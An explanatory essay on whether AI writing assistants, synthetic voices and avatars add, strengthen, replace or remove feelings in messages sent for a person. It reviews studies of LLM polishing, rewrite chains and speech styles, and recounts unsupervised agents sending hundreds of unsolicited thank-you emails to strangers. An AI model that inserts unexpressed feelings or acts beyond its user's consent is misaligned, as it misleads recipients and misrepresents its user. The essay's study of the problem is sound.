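# Should AI intermediaries add emotional signals their principal never expressed?

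## The person, the AI that speaks for them and the recipient

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which a computer system writes, edits or delivers a message for one of them. Examples range from a phone keyboard that finishes a sentence to an email program that drafts a whole reply, a synthetic voice that makes a phone call or an avatar that appears on video with somebody's face. Many of these systems address emotional tone as well as grammar. Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026), in *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, count Grammarly and Apple Intelligence among the products that now advise users on how a message comes across emotionally. Assistants that draft from a short instruction can go further and add warmth, regret or enthusiasm that the person never expressed. This raises the question of whether the message is honest towards its recipient,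 and the separate question of whether it is faithful to the person in whose name it is sent.

One small exchange illustrates most of the issues. A user has arranged to meet someone on Thursday, types "Can't make Thursday. Friday?" and leaves the sending to an assistant. The assistant sends "I'm so sorry, I was really looking forward to Thursday!" and then asks about Friday. The draft showed no feeling, unless offering another day counts as a faint sign of wanting to meet. The version that arrives has five signs of feeling in it, and the recipient could infer something from each:

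- "sorry": the user regrets cancelling, or at least accepts that cancelling is a nuisance.
- "so": the regret is strong, stronger than a routine change of plan calls for.
- "looking forward to Thursday": the user wanted this meeting before the problem came up. The recipient might go on to conclude that the user values their company, and that whatever got in the way was important.
- "really": the user wanted it a good deal.
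- the exclamation mark: the user is warm, perhaps eager, and means the rest.

Even punctuation affects how readers see a sender. Yin, Appel and Wakslak, in *Nice to meet you.(!) Gendered norms in punctuation usage*, tested exclamation marks on thousands of participants. According to Nautilus' *Your Exclamation Points Speak Volumes!* (2025), readers tended to see messages with exclamation marks as warmer and more enthusiastic, but also as less analytical and less powerful, so adding one could also hurt the user. In a 2025 study by Lev-Ari, described in The Psychologist, written apologies with longer words came across as more sincere. The magazine suggests "enormously sorry" over "really sorry". Hagedorn and colleagues compared how 408 recipients rated original negotiation messages and versions that users had revised on an assistant's tone advice. The revisions changed the recipients' impression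 of the sender and their willingness to make concessions. The experiment is based on the theory that people treat an expressed emotion as information about the other person's state, intentions and attitudes, and act on it.

Some friendly words carry very little information about the sender's feelings. "Kind regards" is *conventional courtesy*, a polite formula that recipients do not normally read as a report of feeling, and a bare "sorry" in a message about scheduling comes close to it. The exclamation mark may be becoming a formula too. The linguist Gretchen McCulloch, quoted by Rice Business, describes a single one as a marker of sincerity more than of intensity, and the same article describes an "inflation" in which one mark is barely enough. Where everybody writes "Thanks!", an assistant that adds the mark may only be keeping its user from sounding cold. "I was really looking forward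 to Thursday" is harder to excuse as a formula, because it concerns a particular day and state of mind. People do write that without meaning it, though, so the line between a formula and a report of feeling is not sharp.

### Principal, intermediary and recipient

The user in the example is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the AI writes, speaks or appears. The assistant is the *intermediary*, an AI system that modifies, generates or delivers a message for a principal. The person the user was due to meet on Thursday is the *recipient*. An *emotional signal* is any word, tone of voice, facial expression or gesture from which a recipient infers what someone feels. It counts as *added* when it appears in the delivered message but the principal neither expressed it nor specifically asked for it. If a user types "tell them I'm so sorry", the apology the assistant writes does not count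 as added, because the user asked for it.

Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, gave the field its standard definition: mediated communication between people in which a computational agent acts on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. They compare this arrangement to the principal–agent relationship in economics, in which one party delegates some authority to another. The definition does not depend on how the system works internally, so it covers both autocorrect and current language models. It excludes Siri and Alexa, which do not represent anyone, and ranking algorithms such as Facebook's news feed, which affect what people see but do not speak for anyone.

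Hancock and colleagues also describe the dimensions on which such systems vary. *Magnitude* is how much the system changes, from a spelling correction to an entirely new message. The number of words changed is a poor guide to the emotional effect, because one exclamation mark after "Thanks" can alter the feeling a reader infers, while a full rewrite of driving directions may not. *Media type* separates text from audio and video, and *synchronicity* separates live exchanges from delayed ones. Both matter more for synthetic voices and avatars than for a message rescheduling lunch. The *optimization goal* is the impression the system is meant to create, such as trustworthiness, humour or dominance. An assistant tuned to make its user likeable will tend to add "so sorry", while one tuned for dominance would cut even a "sorry" that the user had typed. *Role orientation* is the side the system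 serves. The recipient may also have an assistant, which could summarise the message as "can't do Thursday, very apologetic" and so pass on regret that no person expressed.

*Autonomy*, the degree to which the system acts without the sender's supervision, determines whether the principal ever sees the added feeling. Email programs offer smart replies, short ready-made answers that the user picks and can still edit. Hancock and colleagues expected later systems to send birthday wishes, arrange meetings and even hold online dating conversations with little or no supervision. A principal who reads "I'm so sorry" and presses "send" has *ratified* the message. A principal who told the assistant last month to sound regretful whenever it cancels something has *authorised* the regret in advance. Without either, the assistant expresses regret that no person decided to express. The company that built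 the assistant may also have a stake in how it writes. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), Hancock wondered whether an agent that belongs to Google might have interests that conflict with those of the person it writes for.

### What the assistant changes and what the person feels

An intermediary can strengthen a feeling that a draft already shows, insert one that it lacks, replace one with another, or remove one. In the Thursday message, the intermediary inserted a feeling. If the user had typed "Sorry, can't make Thursday", changing it to "I'm so sorry" would have strengthened a feeling instead.

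Psychologists have long listed similar ways that people alter their own facial expressions. Burgoon (2018), in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, describes exaggerating (playing up surprise at an accusation), masking (covering fear with defiance), neutralizing (letting nothing show) and minimizing, which in an edited message would mean partly removing an emotion. *Emotional Intelligence and Mismatching Expressive and Verbal Messages* recounts that Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen also listed simulation, which is showing an emotion the person does not feel at all. People do this in text too. Liu (2023), in *Are you really smiling?*, had 1,289 Japanese participants answer chat messages with emojis and found that those toning down their expression tended to send smiling emojis in negative situations. A user's own draft may therefore already differ from what the user feels.

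A person who fakes a smile generally knows what they actually feel, whereas an intermediary works from the draft, perhaps some earlier correspondence, and patterns from other people's writing. Those patterns alone can lead it to express a feeling. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) describes a Smart Reply prototype that suggested "I love you" in answer to almost anything. The engineers had trained it to produce likely replies, and "I love you" is so common that the system favored it when unsure. They fixed this by roughly dividing out how common each reply was in general, which favored replies that suited the incoming message. This made the suggestions more relevant but gave the system no information about whom the user loved.

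The text shows which operation took place, but only the principal can say how the result compares with what they feel. They may feel the emotion and have shown it, feel it but not have shown it, not feel it, or feel the opposite. *Show Me What You Got*, a paper on posed facial expressions, similarly divides emotions into those people feel and show, those they feel while showing something else, and those they show without feeling any emotion. Unexpressed emotion needs its own category because a bare draft is weak evidence of indifference. Even a face can fail to show what someone feels, and four words typed on a phone give an assistant less to go on. In an experiment Burgoon cites, viewers watched the axe scene from *The Shining*, and none of the 11 who reported only surprise made the textbook surprised face.

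The grid below combines the operations with the states. "It" means the feeling that the sent message conveys, except for removing, where "it" means the feeling that the assistant took out. "Accurate" and "false" describe only whether the message fits the person, not whether sending the message is wrong.

| | Feels it and showed it | Feels it but did not show it | Does not feel it | Feels the opposite |
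|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strengthening** | "Terribly sorry, can't make Thursday" becomes "I'm so, so sorry". Accurate | "Sorry, can't make Thursday", from someone badly upset about it, becomes "I'm so sorry". Contested | The same "Sorry", typed out of habit, becomes "I'm so sorry". Contested | The same "Sorry", from someone glad to cancel, becomes "I'm so sorry". False |
| **Inserting** | "Can't make Thursday, gutted" gains "I was really looking forward to it". Accurate | "Can't make Thursday", from someone who had been counting the days, gains the same sentence. Contested | "Can't make Thursday", from someone indifferent, gains the same sentence. Contested | "Can't make Thursday", from someone who dreaded it, gains the same sentence. False |
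| **Replacing** | "Furious with work, and sad to miss Thursday" becomes "So sad to miss Thursday". Accurate about the sadness | "Furious with work, Thursday's off", from someone also sad, becomes "So sad to miss Thursday". Contested | "You've moved this twice already", from someone merely annoyed, becomes "So sad to miss Thursday". False | "Glad Thursday's off" becomes "So sad to miss Thursday". False |
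| **Removing** | "I'm furious you moved this again. Friday?" becomes "Friday?" Contested | The draft has nothing to remove | "So sad!! Can't make Thursday", typed for form's sake, becomes "Can't make Thursday". Accurate | The same "So sad!!", from someone relieved, disappears too. Accurate |

The hardest disagreements are about feelings the principal has but did not express. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, studied 131 public posts, videos and articles about people using AI in their romantic lives. They distinguish *feeling labor*, the inner work of having an emotion, from *articulation labor*, the work of putting it into words that a partner can receive. They argue that nobody can feel an emotion for someone else, but others can help with the wording, as friends and greeting cards always have. Many of the users they quote describe the AI as a translator;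 one wrote that "the feeling was already there". On that view, if the user had been looking forward to Thursday, the assistant only put an existing feeling into words.

I doubt that the defence stretches quite so far.

The users in that study had told the chatbot that they were sorry and asked for help saying so. The user in the Thursday example gave no hint of any feeling, so an assistant that adds the right one does so by luck. The user may also have kept quiet on purpose, perhaps to cool a friendship without revealing how much Thursday had mattered. Wang and Luppi report that people disagree about whether it is enough for the feeling to be the sender's own. Their search terms, such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", pulled in troubled cases, so the study is better evidence of what people argue about than of how often they argue.

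When the principal feels nothing in particular, the dispute is about how recipients read the words. If "I'm so sorry" is conventional courtesy, the principal can send it without misleading anyone. That argument is weaker for the claim about looking forward to Thursday.

Removing emotional signals is contested for a different reason. *Polishing* means having a language model rewrite a message to improve it before it is sent. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an openly hostile comment that reads as neutral after polishing. The assistant has added no emotional words, yet the recipient may wrongly infer that the writer was calm. But people often hold back anger deliberately, and a user who asks for polishing may want the assistant to remove theirs from the message.

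### Whose feeling the words report

In the Thursday message, "I" means the user, because the message goes out under the user's name. The question changes when an AI signs in its own name. On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, received an email expressing "deep gratitude" for his work. It was signed by Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, and came with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, traced it to AI Village, a project that gives AI agents open-ended goals and lets them work largely unsupervised. The goal that week was to do random acts of kindness, and according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of appreciation emails before complaints arrived.

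Pike was furious, but the case did not involve any person's gratitude. Willison objected that thanks from an AI system cannot feel meaningful and that the agents were wasting strangers' time. He also mentions the backlash against a Google advertisement in which the AI model Gemini helps a child write to their hero. In that case the admiration is the child's, so one can ask whether the letter reports it faithfully.

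Chatbots that apologise for their own mistakes are in the same category as Pike's email. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of such apologies, raises the objection that an apology is a speech act, something a speaker does by saying it, and therefore requires beliefs and intentions. The objection takes another form for the Thursday message, because the user has beliefs and intentions but the apology may have no connection to them.

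An AI can tell the recipient that it is writing the message and still attribute regret to its user, as in "This is an automated assistant. My user can't make Thursday and is so sorry." Stanford HAI compares AI writing tools to Cyrano de Bergerac, who writes love letters to Roxane for a less articulate man. The comparison fails because Cyrano loves Roxane himself, so his letters express a real feeling but credit it to someone else. In the message about Thursday, leaving aside whether AI systems feel anything, only the user could have been sorry.

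### Deceiving the recipient and misrepresenting the principal

Critics can object to added emotion on two grounds. The first is that it deceives the recipient by giving them a false belief about what the principal feels, though theories of lying differ on whether a false belief is enough or someone must also intend it. The second is that it misrepresents the principal by expressing, in their name, a feeling they did not agree to express, either beforehand or on seeing the message. Both concerns appear in the research that *Rewriting the Self* (2026) reviews. Users fear that AI text misrepresents their personal voice, and recipients find AI-mediated messages, especially apologies, less authentic.

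The charges of deception and misrepresentation often apply together, as when an unsupervised assistant sends the Thursday message for an indifferent user and the recipient believes it. But if the user had been dreading Thursday, reads the assistant's version, likes it and sends it, only the first charge applies. The user approved the message, so the assistant hasn't misrepresented them, but the recipient is deceived into believing the user was disappointed.

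Now suppose the assistant sends the message without showing it to the user, and the recipient has already had dozens of messages from this assistant. The recipient knows it writes "I'm so sorry" for every cancellation, so doesn't take the phrase as a sign that the user feels regret. The message deceives nobody, but it still misrepresents the user, because it expresses in the user's name, and in a gushing style the user dislikes, a feeling the user never had and never agreed to express.

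Recipients as aware as this one are probably uncommon. Hancock and colleagues suggested that readers might stop trusting tone as evidence about the sender once they understood that AI edits it, or might keep attributing everything to the sender, much as they blame the writer and not the spellchecker for spelling errors. The second possibility seems to hold for ordinary unlabelled messages. Zhu and Molnar's 2026 experiment, presented in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, found that most people do not suspect AI in a personal message, and that those who know AI was used call the sender lazy or insincere. A label pushes readers towards the first possibility. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that readers treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's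 moral character.

How serious either charge is depends on the relationship. Hancock and colleagues point out that many people would find it perfectly acceptable for software to open a blinking person's eyes in a photograph, even though this misrepresents what happened. They also suggest that people may tolerate strategic self-presentation in business but consider it deceptive between romantic partners. A supplier who reads "I was really looking forward to Thursday!" will probably just check whether Friday is free, while a partner may remember having been told that.

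## How writing assistants change the feeling in a message

An assistant that composes a whole message from a bare instruction, like the one in the Thursday example, can easily be built to gush. But tests on essays, tweets, personal stories and online comments show that everyday writing tools generally alter feeling too, even when a user asks only for better prose or corrected grammar. Whether a feeling gets stronger or weaker depends on the feeling and the kind of text. Emotional vocabulary often increases, hostility and rudeness decrease, and people who started out sounding quite different end up sounding alike. The size of the change also varies a great deal between models, and one model hardly changed anything.

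### Smart replies

The early experiments concerned smart replies. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023), pairs of people chatted with and without these suggested replies. With the suggestions, conversations went faster and contained more positive emotional language, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people judged a partner more harshly if they suspected that partner of using the suggestions, whether or not the suspicion was right.

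Later work suggests that the penalty also applies when recipients know about the AI. Chen and Chen cite a 2023 experiment by Bingjie Liu, Kang and Wei, in which people who learned that a friend had used AI help to write to them thought the friend had made less effort, and were less satisfied with the friendship. Zhu and Molnar found, however, that most people never suspect AI in a personal message. Together, these results suggest that in everyday use senders usually benefit from the warmer words and face the penalty only if somebody finds out.

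A smart reply is a mild case, because the user sees the warm words and picks them. Editing tools change words that the user has already chosen.

### More emotional words, fewer personal ones

The closest comparison between human and AI editing comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). It used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for five kinds of edit: a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completing the essay and expanding it. The students' own revisions show what people did with the same comments.

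To measure emotion, the researchers counted words with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a list that links English words to eight emotions, such as fear, joy and trust, and to positive or negative sentiment. The students' revisions typically moved each category by less than 5%. In the general revisions by the models, positive words rose by 37–54%, trust-related words by 17–53% and negative words by 24–38%. The shifts were even larger when the models worked without the expert's comments. (The paper's introduction speaks of "roughly doubling" positive and negative sentiment, and Chen and Chen repeat the doubling, but the measured increases for general revisions are well short of that.)

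None of the edit instructions called for more emotion. In one example, Claude Haiku was instructed to correct the grammar of a student's text that ended with "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Haiku dropped "perhaps" and wrote that America is not ready until it can "truly reap their advantages". This changed the conclusion and added some enthusiasm that the student had not shown.

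A word list measures emotion only crudely, though. An essay can score higher on trust because it calls investment in self-driving cars "the responsible course", as one GPT-5-mini revision did, without its author expressing trust in anybody. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60% in the general revisions and by 31–56% when asked for minimal edits, so the essays became less personal as they became more emotional. Argumentative essays about cars contain few statements of what a particular person feels, such as "I'm so sorry", and a count of emotional words cannot show how often an assistant would add one.

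Personal stories are a better test, and they show a similar but weaker pattern. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 first-person accounts of real experiences, taken from Reddit and recorded oral histories. Each model rewrote each account under three different instructions, producing 2,700 rewrites. When told simply to improve the story, the models increased emotion words by 14.4% on the same NRC list and reduced first-person pronouns by about 9% and contractions by 31%. Changing "improve" to "rewrite" made little difference to the overall pattern.

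Van Nuenen's examples show what such numbers can mean for a single writer. In one, a person writing after a breakup says "I can't stop crying" in the middle of a long, breathless run of clauses. GPT-5.4 kept the feelings and nearly all the facts but wrote "I cannot stop crying", in tidy sentences. The rewrite added no grief, but it makes the person sound more composed.

In another story, the narrator messages a stranger who seems upset, cheers them up, and feels "nothing but the purest form of happiness". Claude Sonnet's version has the narrator feeling "Not proud, not accomplished—just genuinely, quietly happy". The narrator never mentioned pride or described the happiness as quiet. This is much closer to the Thursday message, because the assistant added claims about what the narrator felt, even though it had been instructed to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone. Van Nuenen chose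 examples with large effects, so most rewrites will be milder.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. Those who had the model generate much of their essay rated it less creative and less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. The heavy users' essays were also 69% more likely to stay neutral on the question. People will apparently approve text that they don't think sounds like them, so a user's decision to send a message is weak evidence that it matches what they feel.

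Abdulhai and colleagues guess that models do this because of how they are trained. Developers train commercial models on people's ratings of their answers, and do not train them to model what each user wants. A model that learns to please raters in general may drift towards prose that most people find persuasive, which would mean both more emotion and more argument. The study did not test this explanation.

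### Polishing as a channel

Counting words in the sent text leaves out the recipient. A rewrite could double the emotional vocabulary without changing what anyone infers about the sender, or change one word and alter the inference completely. Chen and Chen, whose example of a hostile comment turning neutral appeared earlier, built a test suite called MEZZO to measure the inference itself. They treat polishing as a communication channel, roughly like a phone line that may distort a voice:

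1. The sender is in some state, *s*, such as being very angry or slightly distressed.
2. The sender writes a message, *m*, which shows that state more or less clearly.
3. The polisher rewrites *m* into a new message, Π(*m*).
4. A reader sees only Π(*m*) and forms an estimate of the state, *ŝ*.

The channel works well if *ŝ* follows *s* across many senders, so that angrier people come across as angrier. For *s*, Chen and Chen use existing human annotations of the original messages, so the benchmark for toxicity and politeness is what annotators saw in the draft. It excludes any feeling the sender kept entirely hidden.

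The study used 33,841 English messages. Most carry labels for one or more of six social signals: emotion intensity, politeness, toxicity, irony, empathy and distress. The rest carry labels for sentiment or topic, which polishing should not change, and serve as a comparison. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, polished the messages: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The main request was something a user might well type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

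*Retention* is how much of a signal survives. It compares how well the reader's estimates track the sender's state after polishing with how well they did before:

retention = correlation of *s* with estimates from the polished text ÷ correlation of *s* with estimates from the original text

For toxicity under Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation fell from 0.830 to 0.345, so retention is 0.345 ÷ 0.830, or 42%. The table gives the main signals for that model, and its last column shows the correlation for a new reader that Chen and Chen trained on polished messages.

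| Signal | Original text | Polished text | Retention | Polished text, retrained reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.830 | 0.345 | 42% | 0.533 |
| Politeness | 0.575 | 0.387 | 67% | 0.488 |
| Distress | 0.584 | 0.503 | 86% | 0.496 |
| Emotion intensity | 0.771 | 0.718 | 93% | 0.718 |
| Empathy | 0.452 | 0.428 | 95% | 0.430 |

Writing assistants weaken hostility and rudeness the most and preserve warmer signals fairly well. Paraphrasing alone does not seem to cause this. Chen and Chen also translated every message into German and back, which changed 21% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) but kept 89–100% of each social signal.

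Retention can miss added emotion because it is based on correlation, which depends on how senders compare with one another and not on the overall level. If an assistant made every sender sound more regretful by the same amount, retention would be 100%, although every recipient would get an exaggerated impression of the sender's regret.

Chen and Chen sort the messages into ten groups by the sender's state and plot a *compression curve*, which compares the reader's average estimate from the polished text with the average estimate from the original for each group. If polishing changed nothing, the points would lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal show that polishing raised the signal. Where the curve is flatter than the diagonal, polishing made senders in different states read more alike. The name comes from audio engineering, where a compressor narrows a recording's range by turning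 down the loud parts. For toxicity under Llama-3.1-8B, the curve has a slope of 0.59 up to a bend and only 0.06 beyond it, so above the bend, two comments that read one unit apart as typed read 0.06 units apart once polished.

For distress and empathy, by contrast, the assistant seems to add feeling. Messages read as more distressed after Llama-3.1-8B polished them, whatever the sender's initial level of distress. The increase was 0.61 standard deviations for the calmest fifth of senders and 0.27 for the most distressed fifth. A calm person who asked only for polish therefore came across as noticeably more upset. Messages also read as more empathetic, by 0.32 standard deviations at the low end of empathy and 0.22 at the high end. Chen and Chen connect these increases with the extra emotional vocabulary that Abdulhai and colleagues found.

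Under the same request, Qwen3-14B did little of this. It changed 10% of the tokens, against 36% for Llama-3.1-8B, kept at least 94% of every social signal, and left every curve within 0.19 standard deviations of where it started. Machine editing therefore doesn't always add distress. For toxicity and politeness, most of the variation tracks how much of the message a model rewrites. Each additional 10% of tokens changed went with a drop of 9.7 percentage points in toxicity retention and 7.8 in politeness retention.

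Llama-3.1-8B removed exclamation marks from 71% of the messages that had them, and intensifiers (words like "so" and "really") from 65%. This fits badly with the Thursday message, because the model would usually remove three of the five signs of feeling in "I'm so sorry, I was really looking forward to Thursday!" Tools that polish finished text and tools that draft from a short instruction may change messages in quite different ways, and we can infer little from the evidence on polishing about how often drafting tools add effusive language.

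### A shift or a collapse

Recipients might learn to correct for the distortion, but whether they can depends on its type. Suppose an assistant turns every "sorry" into "so sorry" and every "so sorry" into "so, so sorry". Chen and Chen call this a *shift*, and a recipient who notices it can mentally delete one "so". If the assistant instead turns both "sorry" and "so sorry" into "so sorry", the result is a *collapse*. The recipient then can't tell which sender was sorrier, even if they know exactly how the tool works, because both messages read the same.

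To separate the two, Chen and Chen trained a new reader on polished messages. Whatever it could recover must have been a shift, and they treat the rest as collapse. For toxicity the new reader recovered 39% of the loss, and for politeness 54%. For distress it recovered none. The distress loss was much smaller to begin with, but practice did not help with it. (This concerns the comparison between senders. A reader who knew that polished messages run about half a standard deviation too distressed could still subtract that from all of them.)

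They also gave a second AI reader a note saying that an AI writing assistant had polished the message and may have changed its tone, and told it to judge what the original writer felt. For toxicity, this closed 6% of the gap. For distress, the informed reader did slightly worse than the uninformed one, with a correlation with the annotated state of 0.390 compared with 0.430. Telling a reader only that AI was involved does not restore what the rewrite removed, and it may lead the reader to correct in the wrong direction.

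Only models read the polished messages in these tests. The trained readers were versions of RoBERTa-large, a small language model that learned to score messages from human-labelled examples, and the reader given the note was Qwen3-14B. The 0.61 figure therefore means that a scoring model rated calm people's messages as more distressed. This makes it likely, but does not establish, that a friend or a boss would read them that way. Hagedorn and colleagues' 408 recipients did respond to edits of this sort, but nobody has yet measured a compression curve with human readers. The four polishers are also small and much less capable than the models in current commercial products. Chen and Chen acknowledge that commercial systems may compress differently, but note that they have no evidence that those systems compress less.

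### Feeling that rewriting takes out

Other experiments have found that writing assistants mostly remove feeling. *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* (Maddox, 2026) describes work by Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal at Warwick Business School. They had a language model paraphrase 50,000 tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021, keeping within Twitter's length limit. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became milder, but the negative ones changed more, so the average tweet became slightly more positive. The team found the same softening in thousands of product reviews, and again with a more advanced model.

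This seems to contradict the essay study, in which positive and negative words both increased. Differences between the starting texts probably explain much of this. Students arguing about traffic policy write fairly flat prose, while people tweeting about climate change often write in anger or delight. If models move writing towards a moderate level of expressed emotion, flat text should gain feeling and heated text should lose it. Van Nuenen found a similar pattern with contractions, which fell in transcripts of speech but rose slightly in stories that were already formal. The distress results fit this explanation less well, since the most distressed messages in MEZZO also gained some distress. No study has yet given the same assistant flat and heated versions of the same message with the same polishing request.

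In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) did use such versions, but with a different task. They wrote five versions of a social media post about leaving a job and moving to a new city, ranging from a flat announcement to one in capitals that mentioned shaking and crying. They gave each version to Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps.

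An AI judge rated emotional intensity from 1 to 7. When all five versions were passed along together in one text, the gap between the most and least intense content shrank from 4.54 points to 1.29, mostly because the most intense content fell from 6.85 to 2.51. The least intense content started near the bottom of the scale and fell from 2.31 to 1.22. When the versions were passed along separately, the medium one changed least.

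An instruction to pass on "the important parts" is a request for a summary, and summaries naturally drop feeling. Real emails also don't pass through a hundred assistants, although most of the decline in intensity happened within the first ten steps. The setup is most informative about messages that pass through both the sender's assistant and the recipient's. Those two assistants could reduce a sincere apology to "can't do Thursday".

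In a companion study, Ghafouri and Ferrara had a model repeatedly rewrite posts that expressed anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope. After 100 rewrites, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious. They then asked the model to share the text with a human reader, and after that single rewrite only 27% still read as anxious, while 55% read as hopeful. The share of angry posts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%, and 37% turned hopeful. Joyful posts stayed joyful. The instruction did not mention tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara think the model treats being helpful to people as being positive. This is the replacing operation from the grid in the previous section, since the model replaces the sender's worry with optimism they never expressed. The texts had already been rewritten a hundred times, so a fresh message might change less.

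About 200 people in this experiment read either original posts or versions that had been through the whole chain, and rated how genuine the posts felt on a 7-point scale. Ratings fell from 5.25 to 3.72 for a low-intensity post and from 6.02 to 4.74 for a high-intensity one. Readers of the processed versions also felt they understood the author's feelings less well. People may notice something wrong with heavily processed emotional text, but there would be much less to notice after a single light polish.

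### How the average rises while senders grow alike

Some of these studies report more emotion and others report less variety, and both can be true of the same messages, as MEZZO's distress figures show. If a calm writer's message scores 0 for distress and a distressed writer's scores 2, in standard deviations, polishing by Llama-3.1-8B raises the scores to about 0.61 and 2.27. Both messages now sound more distressed, with the average up from 1 to 1.44, but the difference between them has shrunk from 2 to 1.66, which makes it slightly harder to tell which writer is actually distressed.

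The tweets' average sentiment rose for a different reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an angry tweet scores −4 and a happy one +4, and that paraphrasing softens them to −2 and +3. The average rises from 0 to +0.5, although the assistant has made nobody sound happier. In an account by Warwick Business School, Eshghi describes both less variation in sentiment and an "overall shift towards positivity". A rise in average positivity is therefore poor evidence that an assistant adds warmth, because the assistant may only be removing anger.

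Researchers at the University of Warwick analysed 4,820 student reports, containing 17 million words, and found that their tone has become more positive since 2022, whatever the subject. We would expect this if many students were using AI tools, but the researchers did not check who had used them. We also can't tell from the trend alone whether enthusiasm was added or complaints were removed.

It can matter more to a recipient that different people's messages become alike than that each message expresses more or less emotion. If one friend writes "so sorry" when cancelling and another just writes "can't make it", the recipient can learn something from the contrast. Once both use the same assistant, the recipient may learn nothing from it. Van Nuenen measured how far writers lose their distinctness by trying to match each rewritten story to its original on stylistic features. Random guessing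 would succeed 0.3% of the time. The matching succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude Sonnet's and 1.0% of Gemini's. This test measured style in general, and a rewrite that loses the author's style may still include a plain statement that the author was heartbroken.

Chen and Chen simulated sorting through many messages when half the senders had polished theirs with Llama-3.1-8B. A reader trained on ordinary text had to pick out the most hostile tenth. It found 73% of the hostile senders who had not polished their messages and 6% of those who had. Polishing barely changed the rankings by distress, which is reassuring for anyone who sorts messages to decide who needs help first. Chen and Chen also cite an estimate that by late 2024 about 18% of the consumer complaints filed with a US financial regulator showed signs of AI assistance.

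The Warwick team checked whether softened text could also mislead researchers. They repeated an earlier study of how the COVID-19 pandemic affected feeling in climate tweets, using paraphrased tweets instead of the originals. Several results kept the same broad direction, but some effects weakened and the statistical significance of some factors changed.

### Asking the assistant to keep the tone

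Users can ask an assistant to preserve the emotion in their message, and several of these teams tested this. Chen and Chen asked for the writer's "exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity" to be kept, including how angry or distressed the message sounded. Qwen3-14B changed 2% of the tokens, down from 10% under the plain request, so it preserved the tone by hardly polishing at all. Llama-3.1-8B still changed 37%, as much as before. Its toxicity retention improved from 42% to 64%, but its distress retention went from 86% to 82%, a difference too small to mean much. Its typical polished message was 35% longer than the original, compared with 12% longer under the plain request, though extra length does not necessarily mean extra feeling.

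Van Nuenen's results are more encouraging about added emotion. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the overall change by 32%. The increase in emotion words shrank by about 55%, while the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10–15%. Van Nuenen concludes that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. If that holds for messages, a user who dislikes gushing can reduce it by asking, though the happy narrator who became "quietly happy" shows that the request can also backfire. In the Warwick experiments, a request to preserve sentiment did not eliminate the softening.

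Chen and Chen think that instructions are of limited use because careless writing and hostile writing often look the same. Someone who types "WHERE ARE YOU" may be furious, or may have left caps lock on. An assistant that sees only the message can't tell which, though a good editor who knows the writer can. Chen and Chen argue that developers should measure how well assistants preserve a sender's emotional range and train for it directly.

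For now, users may do better with a narrower request. When Chen and Chen told models to correct only grammar, spelling and punctuation, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B altered 3–6% of the tokens and kept at least 98% of every social signal. Grammar edits preserved less in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, where one removed the student's "perhaps". But those models were editing whole essays and had been given an expert's comments on the argument, so they had much more room and reason to rewrite. For a short message like the one about Thursday, asking only for corrections will probably fix the typos and leave the feeling as the user typed it.

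## How synthetic voices and avatars supply expression

A user who wants a writing assistant to leave the feeling in a message alone can ask it to correct only spelling and grammar, but speech has no equivalent option. If an assistant phones the recipient and says "Can't make Thursday. Friday?", the voice needs a pitch, pace and loudness that the user never specified. The line sounds breezy if spoken quickly with a rising pitch on "Friday?", and disappointed if spoken with a falling pitch and a pause after "Thursday". Even a flat voice may sound bored or annoyed to the recipient. An avatar has the same problem with its mouth and eyebrows.

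Companies that sell synthetic speech treat flatness as one style among many. *Introducing Dragon HD Omni* (GarfieldHe, 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, lists "neutral" among 29 styles for the company's newest voices, along with "regretful" and "joyful". ElevenLabs suggests "flatly" and "deadpan" as directions for its voices, and Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, includes "monotone and flat" among its sample instructions.

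Almost any typed message that software speaks aloud contains added emotional signals, because the user supplied no tone of voice. Knowing that signals were added is therefore less informative for speech than for text. It is more useful to ask who chose the tone and how far it goes beyond what the words convey.

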